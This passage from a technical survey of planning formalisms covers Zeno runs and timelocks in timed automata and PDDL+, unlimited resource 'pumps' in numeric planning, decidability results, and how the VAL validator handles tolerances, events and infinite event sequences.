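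Gómez and Bowman (2007), in *Efficient Detection of Zeno Runs in Timed Automata*, explain how timelocks undermine verification. A timelock can make error states unreachable in the model, so a system that looks safe there can still fail once built. Zeno runs can hide a timelock because engineers often look for deadlocks, which are states where nothing more can happen, and a Zeno run always has another event. A timelock in one part of a system also affects the other parts, because they share one time. Bowman et al. (2005) point out that a collection of timed automata can let t time units pass only if every one of them can. For example, if the model of a ball bouncing in the garage blocks time, the stove in the kitchen stops too.

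The verification tools Kronos and Red check properties only over runs in which time diverges, and discard Zeno runs as they search. Uppaal, another verification tool for timed automata, does not distinguish Zeno runs from other runs, so its users have to rule them out separately. But discarding Zeno runs would not be enough to repair the definition of a successful plan. After the ball drops, there is no infinite run in which time diverges, and a condition on "every run" is satisfied if there are no runs. The definition would also have to require at least one infinite run in which time diverges.

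Fox and Long's definitions don't include this requirement, because under them a plan's validity depends only on finite runs. They limit continuous change to finitely many segments in a finite interval, but they set no similar limit on events. Fox and Long even mention events at arbitrarily small separations as something that PDDL2.1 cannot simulate under ε-separation. Requiring time to diverge after every plan would reject the fire-prevention plan. It would also reject a plan in which a robot finishes all its work and then drops a ball, although the endless bounces do no harm. A modeller might prefer to keep such a plan and correct the model of the ball.

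### Checking that every loop takes time

In a timed automaton, a Zeno run must go round some loop of the graph infinitely often. Stavros Tripakis proposed a simple test called *strong non-Zenoness*. A loop passes if it resets some clock to 0 and requires that same clock to be at least 1 at some point. Each round then takes at least 1 time unit. In a railway model that comes with Uppaal, a train that gets no stop signal takes at least 10 time units to approach a bridge and at least 3 to cross it, so its loop passes the test.

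*How to stop time stopping* describes the test as efficient and notes that it checks one automaton at a time. If every automaton in a network passes, the whole network is free of timelocks caused by Zeno runs. But failing the test does not show that a model has Zeno runs, because some models without them also fail.

Gómez and Bowman made the test more precise. They examine only loops that repeat a single location, since longer loops consist of these. They also accept a loop that fails the test if it can complete a round only together with a loop that passes. But they have to reject some loops that look safe. For example, a loop that resets a clock to 0, then sets it to 4 and then requires it to be above 3 can run without any time passing.

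When this analysis is inconclusive, their tool returns a list of suspicious loops. The user can then build a smaller model around those loops and have Uppaal search it completely. They add a clock that restarts whenever it reaches 1, and check that whenever it reads 0, it later reads 1 on every run. If so, time never stops. Jonas Rinast and Sibylle Schupp published a further static check in 2012. TUHH's *ZenoTool*, a command-line program from Rinast's diploma work in Hamburg, applies an extension of that method to Uppaal models.

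An exact answer takes more computation. Herbreteau and Srivathsan prove that deciding whether a timed automaton has a Zeno run is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it has a run in which time diverges is also PSPACE-complete. Verification tools usually first build a finite graph in which each node groups many clock readings into one *zone*. Uppaal uses a very coarse grouping, which keeps the graph small by recording little about each clock. With this grouping, both questions are NP-complete even when the graph is already available, so nobody knows an efficient general method. With a slightly finer grouping, different for each question, both can be decided from the graph in polynomial time.

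None of these tools accepts PDDL+ models. The loop test could carry over in part, since a modeller can add a timer to a loop of events and require it to reach 1 before the loop repeats. But because the test checks only clocks, it would flag both the ball and the thermostat with thresholds of 15 and 5 degrees. It would be right about the ball, whose flights have no minimum duration, but wrong about the thermostat, because the temperature needs a minimum time to move between the thresholds.

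Fox and Long identify a fragment of PDDL+ that corresponds to timed automata with costs. Its numeric variables are all clocks, except for the cost, and every event must lead to an error state from which nothing further can happen. A run in this fragment contains at most one event, so there is no Zeno sequence of events to detect.

### Programs that search for a first instant

Some models can make a program search forever even though only finitely many events occur in them. *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* calls this *Zeno-like* behaviour. The event calculus is a logic for reasoning about what events change and when. The study uses s(CASP), a program that answers a query by working backwards from it.

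One of its examples is a bank account with 10,000 in it. The customer withdraws 8,000 at time 10 and 1,500 at time 20, which leaves 500. The bank charges a fee of 10, only once, if the balance is below 1,000, so the final balance should be 490. In this logic, however, a withdrawal takes effect at every time after 20 but not at 20 itself, so there is no first moment at which the fee is due. To show that the bank charges it at some time T₁, s(CASP) has to rule out a charge at an earlier time T₂, then at a still earlier time T₃, and so on. It never returns an answer, even when the query is about the balance at time 5.

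The researchers added a detector for this pattern. It stops s(CASP) when the same event comes up at ever earlier times in one line of reasoning, within the same limits and with no minimum gap between those times. It found every case of Zeno-like behaviour in the study's examples, which include lights, a filling vessel and a railway gate.

The detector does not recognise true Zeno sequences such as the ball's bounces, where PDDL+ modellers would need it most, because the gaps shrink but are never arbitrarily small at any given step. The detector stops on the full water-tank model only because that model also contains Zeno-like problems.

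The study gives two repairs for the bank account. The bank can charge the fee a millionth of a time unit after the withdrawal, or a single event can subtract the withdrawal and the fee together. The first repair still lets the withdrawal happen at any time, so it is not the same as dividing time into ticks.

### Repairs that suit the tanks but not the ball

A minimum duration also fixes the water-tank model. Suppose the arm has to stay at each tank for at least 1 time unit. The first three switches are unchanged, but the fourth moves from time 19.0625 to 19.125, when the right-hand tank is down to 48.75. Time then passes 20, and the model correctly shows both tanks running low. s(CASP) took 30 minutes with this fix alone and 10 seconds when it was combined with forward reasoning from one switch to the next. A shorter minimum makes the search slower, because more switches fit into the same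 period.

The same repair lets the ball fall through the floor. After the bounce at time 6, it rises at speed 2.5 and lands again at 6.5. If it can't bounce again until time 7, it will be 2.5 units below the floor and still falling. Howey and colleagues thought that a tiny delay between an event's trigger and its effect might be a promising general rule, but the ball would still fall slightly below the floor during that delay.

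The event calculus study suggests stopping the ball once a bounce is too short, or having each bounce take off a fixed amount of speed. With a fixed loss of 2, the flights last 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 time units, and then the ball lies still. A PDDL+ modeller can get a similar result by adding a second event that sets the speed to 0 if the ball lands at a speed below 0.1, and restricting the bounce event to landings at 0.1 or above. With the original numbers, the ball stops at the ninth landing, 0.016 time units before the limit. Time then keeps advancing, and the stove sets fire to the house at time 10.

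Such changes are specific to one model. The study also mentions a more systematic approach called *regularisation*, which removes Zeno behaviour by modifying the system. Karl Henrik Johansson and colleagues investigated it in 1999.

### The ball in ticks of δ

Discretised PDDL+ avoids converging bounces without any change to the model, because events can occur only at multiples of δ. At each tick, the rule in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* adds δ times the current rate of change to every number. The ball's height therefore changes by δ times its speed, and its speed falls by 10δ. Starting from the first bounce, at height 0 and speed 10, this gives:

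| Flight | Length in continuous time | Length at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.4 |
| 7 and later | halves each time | 0.3 |

Time passes 7, so dropping the ball no longer prevents the fire, but the ball never comes to rest. At each tick it moves at the speed it had at the start of the tick, so it falls a little too far and lands a little too fast. When its bounces are small, this error replaces all the speed it loses on impact. At δ = 0.01 it settles into flights of 0.03 time units instead. These are much lower but ten times as frequent, so a checker has more events to process.

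As δ shrinks, the ball's height and speed after time 7 approach 0, the limit state that a validator could have assigned in continuous time. The state of the lamp, which each bounce toggles, has no such limit. If the lamp starts off, at time 10 it is off with δ = 0.1, after 12 bounces, but on with δ = 0.01, after 103 bounces.

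## When can a plan produce resources without limit?

No rule in PDDL2.1 conserves energy, fuel or money. A quantity rises whenever an action raises it and the action's conditions hold. Fox and Long print an action for recharging a rover that shows how easily this goes wrong:

```
recharge (rover x, waypoint w)     duration = recharge period of x
  needed at the start:    x is at w;  w is in the sun;
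                          energy is at most the capacity
  needed throughout:      x is at w
  changed at the end:     energy rises by duration × recharge rate
```

Let the energy and the capacity both be 80, the recharge period 10 and the rate 11. If a recharge starts at time 1, the test 80 ≤ 80 succeeds. At time 11 the action adds 10 × 11 = 110, which raises the energy to 190, well above the capacity. The condition prevents a recharge when the energy already exceeds the capacity, but it doesn't check whether the added energy will fit.

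The rover can't recharge again until its energy is back down to 80, so recharges that follow one another never take it above 190. Overlapping copies of the action do:

```
1.00: (recharge rover base) [10.00]
1.01: (recharge rover base) [10.00]
1.02: (recharge rover base) [10.00]
```

All three copies start before the first one ends, so each finds the energy at 80. The level then jumps to 190, 300 and 410. Even ε-separation puts no limit on the number of copies, because starting a recharge changes nothing and so doesn't interfere with another start. A thousand copies would leave the rover with 110,080 units. (They need different start times only because identical changes at one instant merge into one.)

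The recharge action also requires sunlight only at its start, so in a model with a sunset, a recharge that begins just before dark still delivers all 110 units.

### Which guard stops which plan

A modeller can tighten the action in several ways, which don't all rule out the same plans. The table gives the final energy, or "invalid" if the guard rules the plan out. The capacity is 80 throughout. The last column uses smaller recharges of 30 units, each of which would fit in the battery on its own.

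| Guard | One recharge of 110, from 80 | Three overlapping, 110 each, from 80 | Three overlapping, 30 each, from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| as printed | 190 | 410 | 140 |
| energy ≤ capacity throughout as well | 190 | invalid | invalid |
| a flag that forbids a second copy | 190 | invalid | invalid |
| room for the whole gain, tested at the start | invalid | invalid | 140 |
| room for the whole gain, tested at the end | invalid | invalid | invalid |

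The invariant in the second row allows the single recharge because it doesn't cover the instant when the action ends. It rules out the three copies in the last column because the third is still running after the second has overfilled the battery. It would allow two copies, because the second would raise the level to 110 just as it ended.

Testing for room at the start stops any single recharge that is too large, but copies that start together are all tested against the same free space. Testing at the end stops them, because the battery is already full when the second copy is tested. Fox and Long use an end test of this kind in their example of heating a pan of water. The heating time may not exceed what the pan needs to reach 100 degrees, given its temperature when the heating ends, so a plan that also warms the pan with a blowtorch must shorten the heating.

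The end test can still let a plan gain energy that does not exist. Suppose a battery with a capacity of 80 is at 70, a recharge delivers 30 units between times 1 and 11, and a dig uses 20 units between times 10 and 20. The model subtracts all 20 units at time 10, which leaves 50, so the 30 new units fit exactly and the level ends at 80. A real battery charging at 3 units per time unit would be full soon after time 4 and would waste the rest of the charge. If the dig uses energy at a steady rate, the real level at time 20 is 62, which is 18 units below the model's.

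### Energy and room as two resources

The remedy is to subtract consumption at the start of an action and add production at its end, a convention Fox and Long call *conservative resource updating*. A test at the start of an action protects a resource only if the change also happens at the start. Suppose a rover has 20 units of energy and each of two digs needs 15. If the digs test the energy level at the start but subtract from it at the end, both can start, and the level falls to 5 and then to −10. The recharge action is conservative about energy, which it adds at the end, but it has the same fault with the battery's free space, which it tests at the start and fills only at the end.

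Fox and Long therefore say that a model with a capacity limit needs two resources, the energy and the room for storing it. A recharge consumes room at its start and produces energy at its end. A dig consumes energy at its start and produces room at its end. Each action also tests, at its start, that there is enough of what it consumes. With a capacity of 80, the two numbers develop like this:

| Time | Change | Energy | Room |
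|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | recharge of 30 starts | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | dig of 20 starts | 30 | 0 |
| 8 | dig ends | 30 | 20 |
| 11 | recharge ends | 60 | 20 |

Energy and room together never exceed 80, so the battery can't overflow. A second copy of the recharge can't start at time 1.01 because no room is left. The plan that gained 18 units can't start its recharge because it has only 10 units of room.

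The convention also forbids some plans that would work. If a battery at 70 gains 30 units and loses 20 over exactly the same period, it rises steadily to 80 and never overflows. In the model, the recharge needs 30 units of room but has at most 10, so the rover must finish digging before it recharges.

### Refuelling in mid-air

Another pair of actions in the PDDL2.1 paper creates fuel from nothing. "Fly" burns fuel continuously and requires the level to stay at or above 0. "Midair-refuel" takes no time, requires only that the plane is in flight, and sets its fuel level to the plane's capacity. Fox and Long use the pair to show that a continuous effect gives the right fuel level even when something else changes it during the flight. They don't need to specify a source for the fuel to show this, and the model contains no tanker.

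Suppose the tank holds 100 units and the plane burns 10 a minute. A full tank lasts 10 minutes, but the plane can make a 60-minute flight if the plan refuels it 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes after take-off. The fuel level falls to exactly 0 before each refuelling, which the invariant allows. The same method works for a flight of any length.

The plane also needs only 0.1 units of fuel to take off, because it can refuel as soon as it is in flight, which is 0.01 minutes after take-off when ε = 0.01.

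The modeller can close the loophole by giving the fuel a source. The refuelling action would require a tanker whose stock is at least the plane's capacity minus its current fuel level, and would subtract that difference from the stock. If the plane starts with 100 units and the tanker with 300, the plane can fly for at most 40 minutes.

### Setting a level instead of adding to it

The refuelling action *assigns* a value, so it can't overfill the tank. The rover's recharge could be rewritten in the same way, so that its end sets the energy to 80. The energy would then be 80 after either one recharge or three overlapping ones.

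However, the assignment also overwrites any change in the energy level during the recharge. Suppose the rover starts recharging at time 1 with a full battery of 80 units and digs at times 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, using 15 units each time. The level falls to 5, and at time 11 the assignment resets it to 80. A charger that supplies 3 units per time unit could have returned at most 30 of the 75 units used, so at least 45 units have no source. The same gain is possible during every later recharge.

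As with the water-heating action, the modeller has to prevent this, and can do so by making every action that uses energy require that the rover isn't recharging. Alternatively, the modeller can go back to using increases and treat room for more energy as a second resource.

### An exchange that doubles the stock

So far, each gain has come from a single faulty action. It can also come from a combination of actions that look harmless one by one:

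```
split      needs 1 a;   a falls by 1, b rises by 2
convert    needs 1 b;   b falls by 1, a rises by 1
```

If one action turns one a into two b, and another turns one b into one a, a plan can double its stock of a each round by converting all of it to b and back. Starting from one a, ten rounds give 1,024 a and take 3,069 actions. With a minimum gap of ε = 0.01 between consecutive actions, the gaps add up to 30.68 time units. A deadline therefore limits the gain only because ε limits how many actions fit before it.

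Such a repeatable gain is a *pump*. Whether the exchange is one depends on the price of an a:

| Price of one a | What a plan can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 b | 1 a → 2 b → 2 a | gain |
| 2 b | 1 a → 2 b → 1 a | no change |
| 3 b | 3 a → 6 b → 2 a | loss |

One way to check a model for pumps is to try to assign each resource a positive value so that no action increases the total value. If converting uses 2 b to make one a, then a can have a value of 2 and b a value of 1. A plan that starts with three a has a total value of 6, so it can never hold more than 6 b, provided that no quantity can go below 0. If converting uses only 1 b, no such values exist. Splitting one a into two b requires a to be worth at least twice as much as b, and converting requires b to be worth at least as much as a. Together, these conditions require b to be worth at least twice its own value, which is impossible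 for a positive value.

If no suitable values exist, then by a theorem of linear algebra, some combination of actions raises at least one quantity overall and lowers none. When actions add and subtract fixed amounts, a computer can find the values or the combination quickly, even for a large model.

The check is conclusive when it finds values, but it raises false alarms because it ignores conditions. It reports the exchange even if the plan starts with no a and no b, in which case neither action can ever happen. It also reports every legitimate source, such as sunlight on a solar panel. For durative actions, adding up the start and end effects is safe only if they consume at the start and produce at the end. An action that adds 50 units at its start and removes them at its end has no net effect, but the plan can use the 50 units in between.

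### A reachable goal or a better score

A pump can cause two problems. If the plan starts with one a and the goal is to own 1,000 b, the exchange makes an otherwise impossible goal reachable, so every valid plan uses the pump. In other models, the goal is reachable without the pump, and using it only improves the plan's score.

PDDL2.1 lets the modeller attach a *metric*, a formula for scoring plans, to a problem. In one of Fox and Long's problems, a truck has to go from Rome to Paris and a car from Paris to Rome, each with 100 units of fuel. The truck uses 35 units. The car has to go through Berlin and uses 40 + 30 = 70. If the metric is the total fuel used, the best score is 105.

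If the metric now rewards the fuel left in the two vehicles, and a new action adds 50 units to either of them, no optimal plan exists. The two journeys leave 95 units, so a plan with k refuellings scores 95 + 50k. The model doesn't limit the size of a tank, so another refuelling always improves the score. The dark basement problem had no shortest plan either, but its plan lengths approached a limit, while these scores grow without limit.

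If the fuel came from a reservoir of 200 units, the planner could refuel four times and the best score would be 295. Fox and Long point out that the problem then involves a trade-off worth studying, between using a limited resource and getting a better score. They regard the unlimited version as ill-defined.

They also maintain that no program can always distinguish the two, because looking for actions that improve the score without using up anything irreplaceable is at least as hard as planning. Suppose we add to any numeric planning problem P a quantity "score", which starts at 0, and an action "bonus", which requires the goal of P and raises the score by 1. We then drop the original goal, so that every plan is acceptable, and ask for the highest score. If P has a solution, a plan can reach P's goal and then repeat "bonus" any number of times, so there is no best plan. If P has no solution,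 the best score is 0. A program that could always recognise a well-defined metric could therefore decide whether any given numeric planning problem has a solution, which is impossible.

A planner that ignores the metric while searching avoids this difficulty. According to Fox and Long, many planners in the 2002 competition did little more than look for a plan that reached the goal and use the metric to score it afterwards.

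### Why no general test exists

The impossibility result behind this argument is the one that Malte Helmert published in 2002. Its proof encodes a register machine, as the proof about event cascades did, but each step of the machine is now an action in the plan instead of an event. The program that adds register A to register B needs three actions:

```
line 0, A empty       needed: at line 0, A = 0    changed: now at line 2
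line 0, A not empty   needed: at line 0, A > 0    changed: A falls by 1, now at line 1
line 1                needed: at line 1           changed: B rises by 1, now at line 0
```

The goal is to reach line 2, where the program halts. If A starts at 2 and B starts at 3, the only plan has five actions and ends with B at 5. Only one action is possible at each step, so a plan exists exactly when the program halts. No method can determine for every program whether it will halt.

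The proof uses only comparisons with 0 and steps of 1, so banning complicated arithmetic doesn't help. But it needs registers that can grow without limit. If every number is a whole number between fixed bounds, the model has finitely many states, so a program can in principle search them all.

There is also no general test for whether plans can produce unlimited resources. If a planning model simulates a program and allows an action that adds a unit of fuel only after the program halts, plans can produce unlimited fuel exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

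### How few numbers are enough

Two registers are enough to simulate any computer, so planning with two numeric variables is undecidable. But in Helmert's construction, the number of facts grows with the length of the program. *Planning over Integers* (Gnad, Helmert and colleagues, 2023) reduces these facts to a single non-numeric variable, which can take several values and so would correspond to several facts in ordinary PDDL. The conditions in this construction compare one number with a constant, and the numeric effects add or subtract constants.

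The proof uses a problem from Lothar Collatz, who conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. The problem was still open when Gnad and colleagues wrote. John Conway studied more general rules, in which the calculation at each step depends on the remainder when the number is divided by a fixed number p. In 1987 he proved that for at least one such rule, no program can decide which starting numbers lead to 1.

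Gnad and colleagues break the multiplication down into additions. A second number, the buffer, counts how many times p fits into the first number, x. With p = 2, the step from 3 to 10 looks like this:

| Action | x | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 |
| take away 2 and count it | 1 | 1 |
| remainder is 1, so triple it | 3 | 1 |
| put back 6 for the 2 taken away | 9 | 0 |
| add 1 | 10 | 0 |

The non-numeric variable records which case applies, so the planner can't mix the rule for odd numbers with the one for even numbers. The goal is x = 1 with an empty buffer. The odd rule increases x and the even rule decreases it, and for Conway's rule no general method can predict whether x will reach 1.

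Without that extra variable, the problem is decidable. *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* (Helal and Lakemeyer, 2025) proves this for models with exactly two numeric variables and no facts. The problem was already known to be decidable with one numeric variable and undecidable with three.

Their proof relies on a *repetition*, an action or sequence of actions that lowers neither quantity in total. They show how to construct one from two actions, one that raises x and lowers y and another that does the reverse. Each action is repeated a number of times equal to the amount by which the other changes y, so that the changes to y cancel. If the total change to x is positive, the result is a pump, as in the exchange, where two conversions and one split leave b unchanged and raise a by 1. If the total is negative, the result is a drain, and if it is 0, the two actions undo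 each other.

Preconditions can prevent a plan from repeating a sequence of actions, even if the sequence raises one variable and leaves the others unchanged. In one of Helal and Lakemeyer's examples, the first action raises y by 1 but requires x to be at most 0, and the second lowers y by 1, raises x by 1 and requires y to be at least 1. Let y be the number of crates in a warehouse and x the number already shipped. From (x, y) = (0, 0), producing a crate and shipping it leads to (1, 0). Because x is now above 0, no crate can ever be produced again. To ship 100 crates, a plan has to produce all 100 before it ships the first.

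Helal and Lakemeyer handle this by dividing the plane of possible states into regions. The same actions are available throughout a region, so a repetition can continue until it leaves the region. Their algorithm stores an endless sequence such as (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), ... as a single item with a starting point and a step. The search always ends when there are two numeric variables, but they say that with more it may never finish, though its answers remain correct.

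### When more can never hurt

In *Barely Decidable Fragments of Planning*, Dekker and Behnke allow any number of quantities but restrict the conditions. All quantities are whole numbers that can't go below 0. An action may require a quantity to be at least some constant, but not at most or exactly some constant. It may also add or subtract constants. They call this *positive numeric planning*. The exchange fits this definition, but the printed recharge action doesn't because it has an upper limit on energy.

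In such a model, extra stock never prevents an action. If a sequence of actions leads from one state to another where every quantity is at least as large, the plan can carry out the same sequence again, as often as it likes. Any quantity that rose the first time therefore grows without limit. A planner can look for this by comparing each new state with the earlier ones on the same path:

| Action | a | b |
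|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| split | 0 | 2 |
| convert | 1 | 1 |

The two actions leave the number of a unchanged and add one b, so repeating them can produce any number of b. After trying them once, the planner can mark b as "as large as needed" and continue from there.

Whole numbers that can't go below 0 can't keep falling, so any endless path that never repeats a state must eventually reach a state at least as large as an earlier one. If the planner has searched every path and found no such pair of states, the comparison also shows that no plan can produce unlimited resources.

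Dekker and Behnke show that planning in this fragment is equivalent to a well-studied problem about *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between places. If goals only require "at least" some amount, planning is EXPSPACE-complete. If they may also require an exact amount, extra stock can be a problem, because a plan that needs exactly 3 b has to get rid of a fourth. Planning is then complete for the class Ackermann, whose time limit grows faster than a tower of exponents 2^(2^(2^…)) as high as the input is long. The problem is still decidable, but this is useful only in principle.

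*Structural* restrictions instead limit which variables may depend on which others. In *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning*, Shleyfman, Gnad and Jonsson (2023) look for decidable cases among models whose conditions each mention only one numeric variable. They exclude conditions such as a + b ≥ 10 because the usual way of rewriting them makes numeric variables depend on each other in a circle, which their methods can't handle. The exchange has such a circle too, since making b uses up a and making a uses up b.

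The next table shows how small the differences between decidable and undecidable models can be. In all of them, effects add or subtract constants.

| Model | Can a program always decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|
| two numbers, no facts | yes (Helal and Lakemeyer) |
| two numbers and one other variable | no (Gnad and colleagues) |
| any number of quantities, only "at least" conditions | yes (Dekker and Behnke) |
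| the same, plus one condition that a quantity is 0 | yes |
| the same, plus two such conditions | no |

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Most ordinary models don't satisfy the assumptions of positive numeric planning, so the comparison can wrongly report a pump. The printed recharge takes the rover from 80 units to 190 and changes nothing else, so the second state is larger, but the rover can't recharge again at 190. Assignments can cause the same error. Refuelling a plane in flight from 30 to 100 units looks like a gain of 70, but refuelling again immediately adds nothing.

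The two-resource model removes the false alarm for the recharge. It replaces the condition that energy be at most some limit with a condition that room be at least some amount, which positive numeric planning allows. A recharge of 30 takes the rover from 50 units of energy and 30 of room to 80 units of energy and 0 of room. Because room has fallen, the comparison doesn't report a pump.

The comparison can also miss real cases of unlimited production. Suppose each purchase of fuel lowers a bank balance by 1, but the modeller forgot to require money in the account. A plan can then include any number of purchases, with the balance falling to −1,000 and below. Because the balance keeps falling, no state is at least as large as an earlier one in every quantity. Dekker and Behnke exclude this case by requiring every action that subtracts from a quantity to have a precondition that there is enough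 of it.

Fractions cause the same problem even when no quantity goes below 0. If each step adds a litre of fuel, halves the fuel's purity and requires only a purity above 0, a plan can produce unlimited fuel because the purity keeps falling but never reaches 0. When all effects add or subtract fixed fractions, a modeller can multiply all the quantities by a common denominator to get whole numbers, but repeated halving produces fractions with no common denominator.

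With durative actions, a planner must also include running actions in the comparison. At time 1.02, after the three overlapping recharges have started, the rover still has 80 units of energy and all facts are unchanged. The extra 330 units will be added only when the recharges end, so the planner would find no difference if it compared only facts and numbers.

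## Which of these plans does a validator accept?

A plan with the three overlapping recharges would still have to pass a plan validator. The best-known validator, VAL, dates from the 2002 planning competition, where the planners produced about 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. In *Validating plans with continuous effects*, Howey and Long (2003) recall that the entrants also relied on VAL while building their planners, because it showed them what the written definitions meant in practice.

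### From a list of actions to a verdict

VAL reads the model and the plan, checks that every object has the right type, and then proceeds like this:

1. It splits each durative action into its start and end, and sorts all changes into happenings.
2. At each happening, it checks the preconditions and rejects the plan if two of the changes are mutex.
3. Between happenings, it adds up the rates of change that act on each number and solves the resulting differential equations. This gives each number as a function of time.
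4. It looks for the moments at which a condition becomes true or false. To test "fuel is at most 60", for example, it finds the roots of the function "60 minus fuel".
5. If an event is due, VAL takes the earliest one, checks the invariants up to that moment, updates the numbers and applies the event. It then searches the rest of the interval again, because the event may have changed the rates.
6. When no events remain, it checks the invariants over the rest of the interval and moves to the next happening.
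7. After the last action, it continues to the last event that follows and tests the goal there.

Howey and Long's main example shows why the roots matter. A generator burns 1 unit of fuel per time unit and starts with a full tank of 60. A spare tank holds another 25 units, which flow into the generator quickly at first and then more slowly, and take 25 time units to drain. The refuelling action has the invariant that the generator holds at most 60. Part of a plan looks like this:

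```
1: (generate generator) [100]
6: (refuel generator tank1) [25]
```

At time t after refuelling starts, the generator holds 55 + t − 0.04t² units. The level is above 60 between t = 6.91 and t = 18.09, so the generator overflows and VAL rejects the plan. Checking only the endpoints would miss the overflow, because the level is 55 at both. If refuelling starts at 7.25 instead, the level peaks at exactly 60 and the invariant holds.

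VAL finds all the roots if the function is a polynomial. Howey and Long show that every number follows a polynomial if no rate of change depends on itself, directly or through other numbers, and no rate involves division by a changing number. VAL also handles simple exponential functions, and it identifies plans whose equations it cannot solve. An option listed on VAL's page at King's College London makes VAL assume that an invariant holds if it is too complex to verify. With that option, "valid" means only that the plan is valid if the assumption is true.

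An invariant with alternatives can hold at both ends of an interval but fail in between. Suppose a temperature must stay below 20 or above 40, and it rises steadily from 10 to 50. The invariant fails as the temperature passes from 20 to 40. VAL therefore works out when each alternative holds and checks that these periods together cover the whole interval. Howey and Long have doubts about plans in which one alternative stops holding at the instant another starts, since no physical executive could rely on such a coincidence.

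VAL tests only some of the ground events each time something changes. In the model with 5 kitchens and 362 matches, lighting one match requires 5 checks, one per kitchen, instead of 1,810.

VAL's search for events has a small loophole. As Howey and colleagues describe it, VAL searches from the time of one action up to, but not including, the time of the next. Suppose the bath is full at time 11 and the plan closes the tap at exactly 11. In Fox and Long's automata, the flood happens before the tap closes. In VAL's procedure, the search stops just short of 11 and the tap closes, so no water is flowing when VAL next checks for the flood, and the flood doesn't happen.

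### One tolerance for two purposes

A computer cannot make all these comparisons exactly. Fox and Long describe a model that requires an action at time √2. A plan can only approximate √2 with a decimal such as 1.41, so the plan is wrong under the exact definitions. With a tolerance of 0.01, a validator can accept 1.41 in place of √2.

Even if a time stamp is within the tolerance, other quantities may not be. Suppose a quantity grows as t², and an action requires it to equal 2. At time 1.41 the quantity is 1.9881, which is 0.0119 too low, so the condition fails at a tolerance of 0.01. At 1.414 the quantity is about 1.9994, and the condition holds.

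Fox and Long used the same number, ε, as the minimum gap between mutex changes. In VAL, the user can set ε, which defaults to 0.01. VAL treats actions as simultaneous if their time stamps are less than ε apart. By default, it rejects the plan in which a match burns for 0.002 time units, because the lighting and the pick-up are mutex and only 0.001 apart. It accepts the same plan when ε is set to 0.0005.

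A larger tolerance makes the validator stricter about timing but more lenient about quantities. Raising it to 1 to stop the person in the basement from picking up coins too fast would also let a rover with 14.5 units of energy start a dig that needs 15.

Because closeness isn't transitive, a tolerance also leaves it unclear which changes belong to the same happening. If changes A, B and C occur 0, 0.006 and 0.012 time units after some instant, and the tolerance is 0.01, a validator could sort them in several ways:

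| Rule | If only A and C are mutex | If only B and C are mutex |
|---|---|---|
| compare every pair | valid | invalid |
| add a change to a happening if it is close to the previous change | invalid | invalid |
| add a change to a happening if it is close to the first change in it | valid | valid |

Under the rule in the middle row, a harmless change B makes the plan invalid because it links A to C. Under the rule in the last row, C starts a new happening, so the validator does not detect a conflict between two changes that are only 0.006 apart. Fox and Long acknowledged in 2003 that they had not solved all of these problems.

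### When rounding changes the facts

When a model has events, a small numerical error can change which facts hold. In the refuelling that starts at 7.25, the fuel level rises to exactly 60 and then falls. Suppose an event wets the floor if the level is at least 60 during refuelling. The event fires in exact arithmetic, but not if the program computes a peak of 59.999999999, and then a later action that needs a dry floor becomes possible. Howey and colleagues describe this difficulty for any curve that only touches a threshold. They add that moving the threshold only shifts the difficulty to curves that touch the new one.

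A numerical error can also make an event fire twice. VAL lets an event fire again only after its condition has been false, so it has to keep checking the condition after the event. Suppose an event counts how often a bath fills up to 100 litres. The bath fills at time 11 and the count rises to 1. If VAL then computes the volume as 99.999999999, it evaluates the condition as false. A moment later the volume passes 100, so the event fires again and the count rises to 2.

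VAL doesn't apply its tolerance to the gap between events, so two mutex events can be as close together as the computer's numerical precision allows. VAL tests them for a conflict only if their computed times are identical. In the model of the tossed coin, heads and tails both require the height to be at most 0, so they occur together and VAL rejects the plan. If the modeller had written one condition as "a third of the height is at most 0", rounding could separate the two events, and the coin would land on one side.

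### Plans with no last event

Howey and colleagues state that VAL does not explicitly handle infinitely many events in a finite time. Given the bouncing ball, it will "fail in an unpredictable manner or never terminate". One possible failure follows from VAL's rule that an event can't fire twice at the same time. After about 50 bounces, the next landing has the same computed time as the one before, so the ball could fall through the floor as the clock moves on.

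They left the problem alone for two reasons. First, the state after the limit is undetermined in most such cases, as with the lamp that each bounce switches. Second, they thought that models of the real world were unlikely to need the feature and that modellers could easily avoid it. They expected users to notice when it happened. But the ball is an obvious model of an ordinary object, and a validator stuck in an endless sequence looks much like a slow one.

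Later releases don't seem to have changed this. The release notes at King's College London list a version for processes and events in May 2006 and several updates up to version 4.2.08 in January 2011, but none of these entries mentions infinite sequences of events.

Events can also continue forever without any Zeno behaviour. If a process heats a room and a thermostat switches the heater every 2 minutes, the switching never ends, and VAL never reaches the point where it should test the goal. Howey and colleagues avoid this in their thermostat model by placing the temperature change inside a durative action of 100 time units, so that all change stops when the plan ends. Fox and Long likewise maintained in their PDDL+ paper that nobody needs to confront the undecidability of validation in practice.

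### A validator with a proof

VAL is a complicated C++ program, and an error in it could make it accept an invalid plan. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in existing validators. Abdulaziz and Lammich built a validator for models without time and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to the axioms.

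Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended this work to durative actions. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL and proved that their validator accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the definition. The proof doesn't cover the part of the validator that reads the input files. The validator also handles only facts, so it can't check plans for models with numbers, processes or events.

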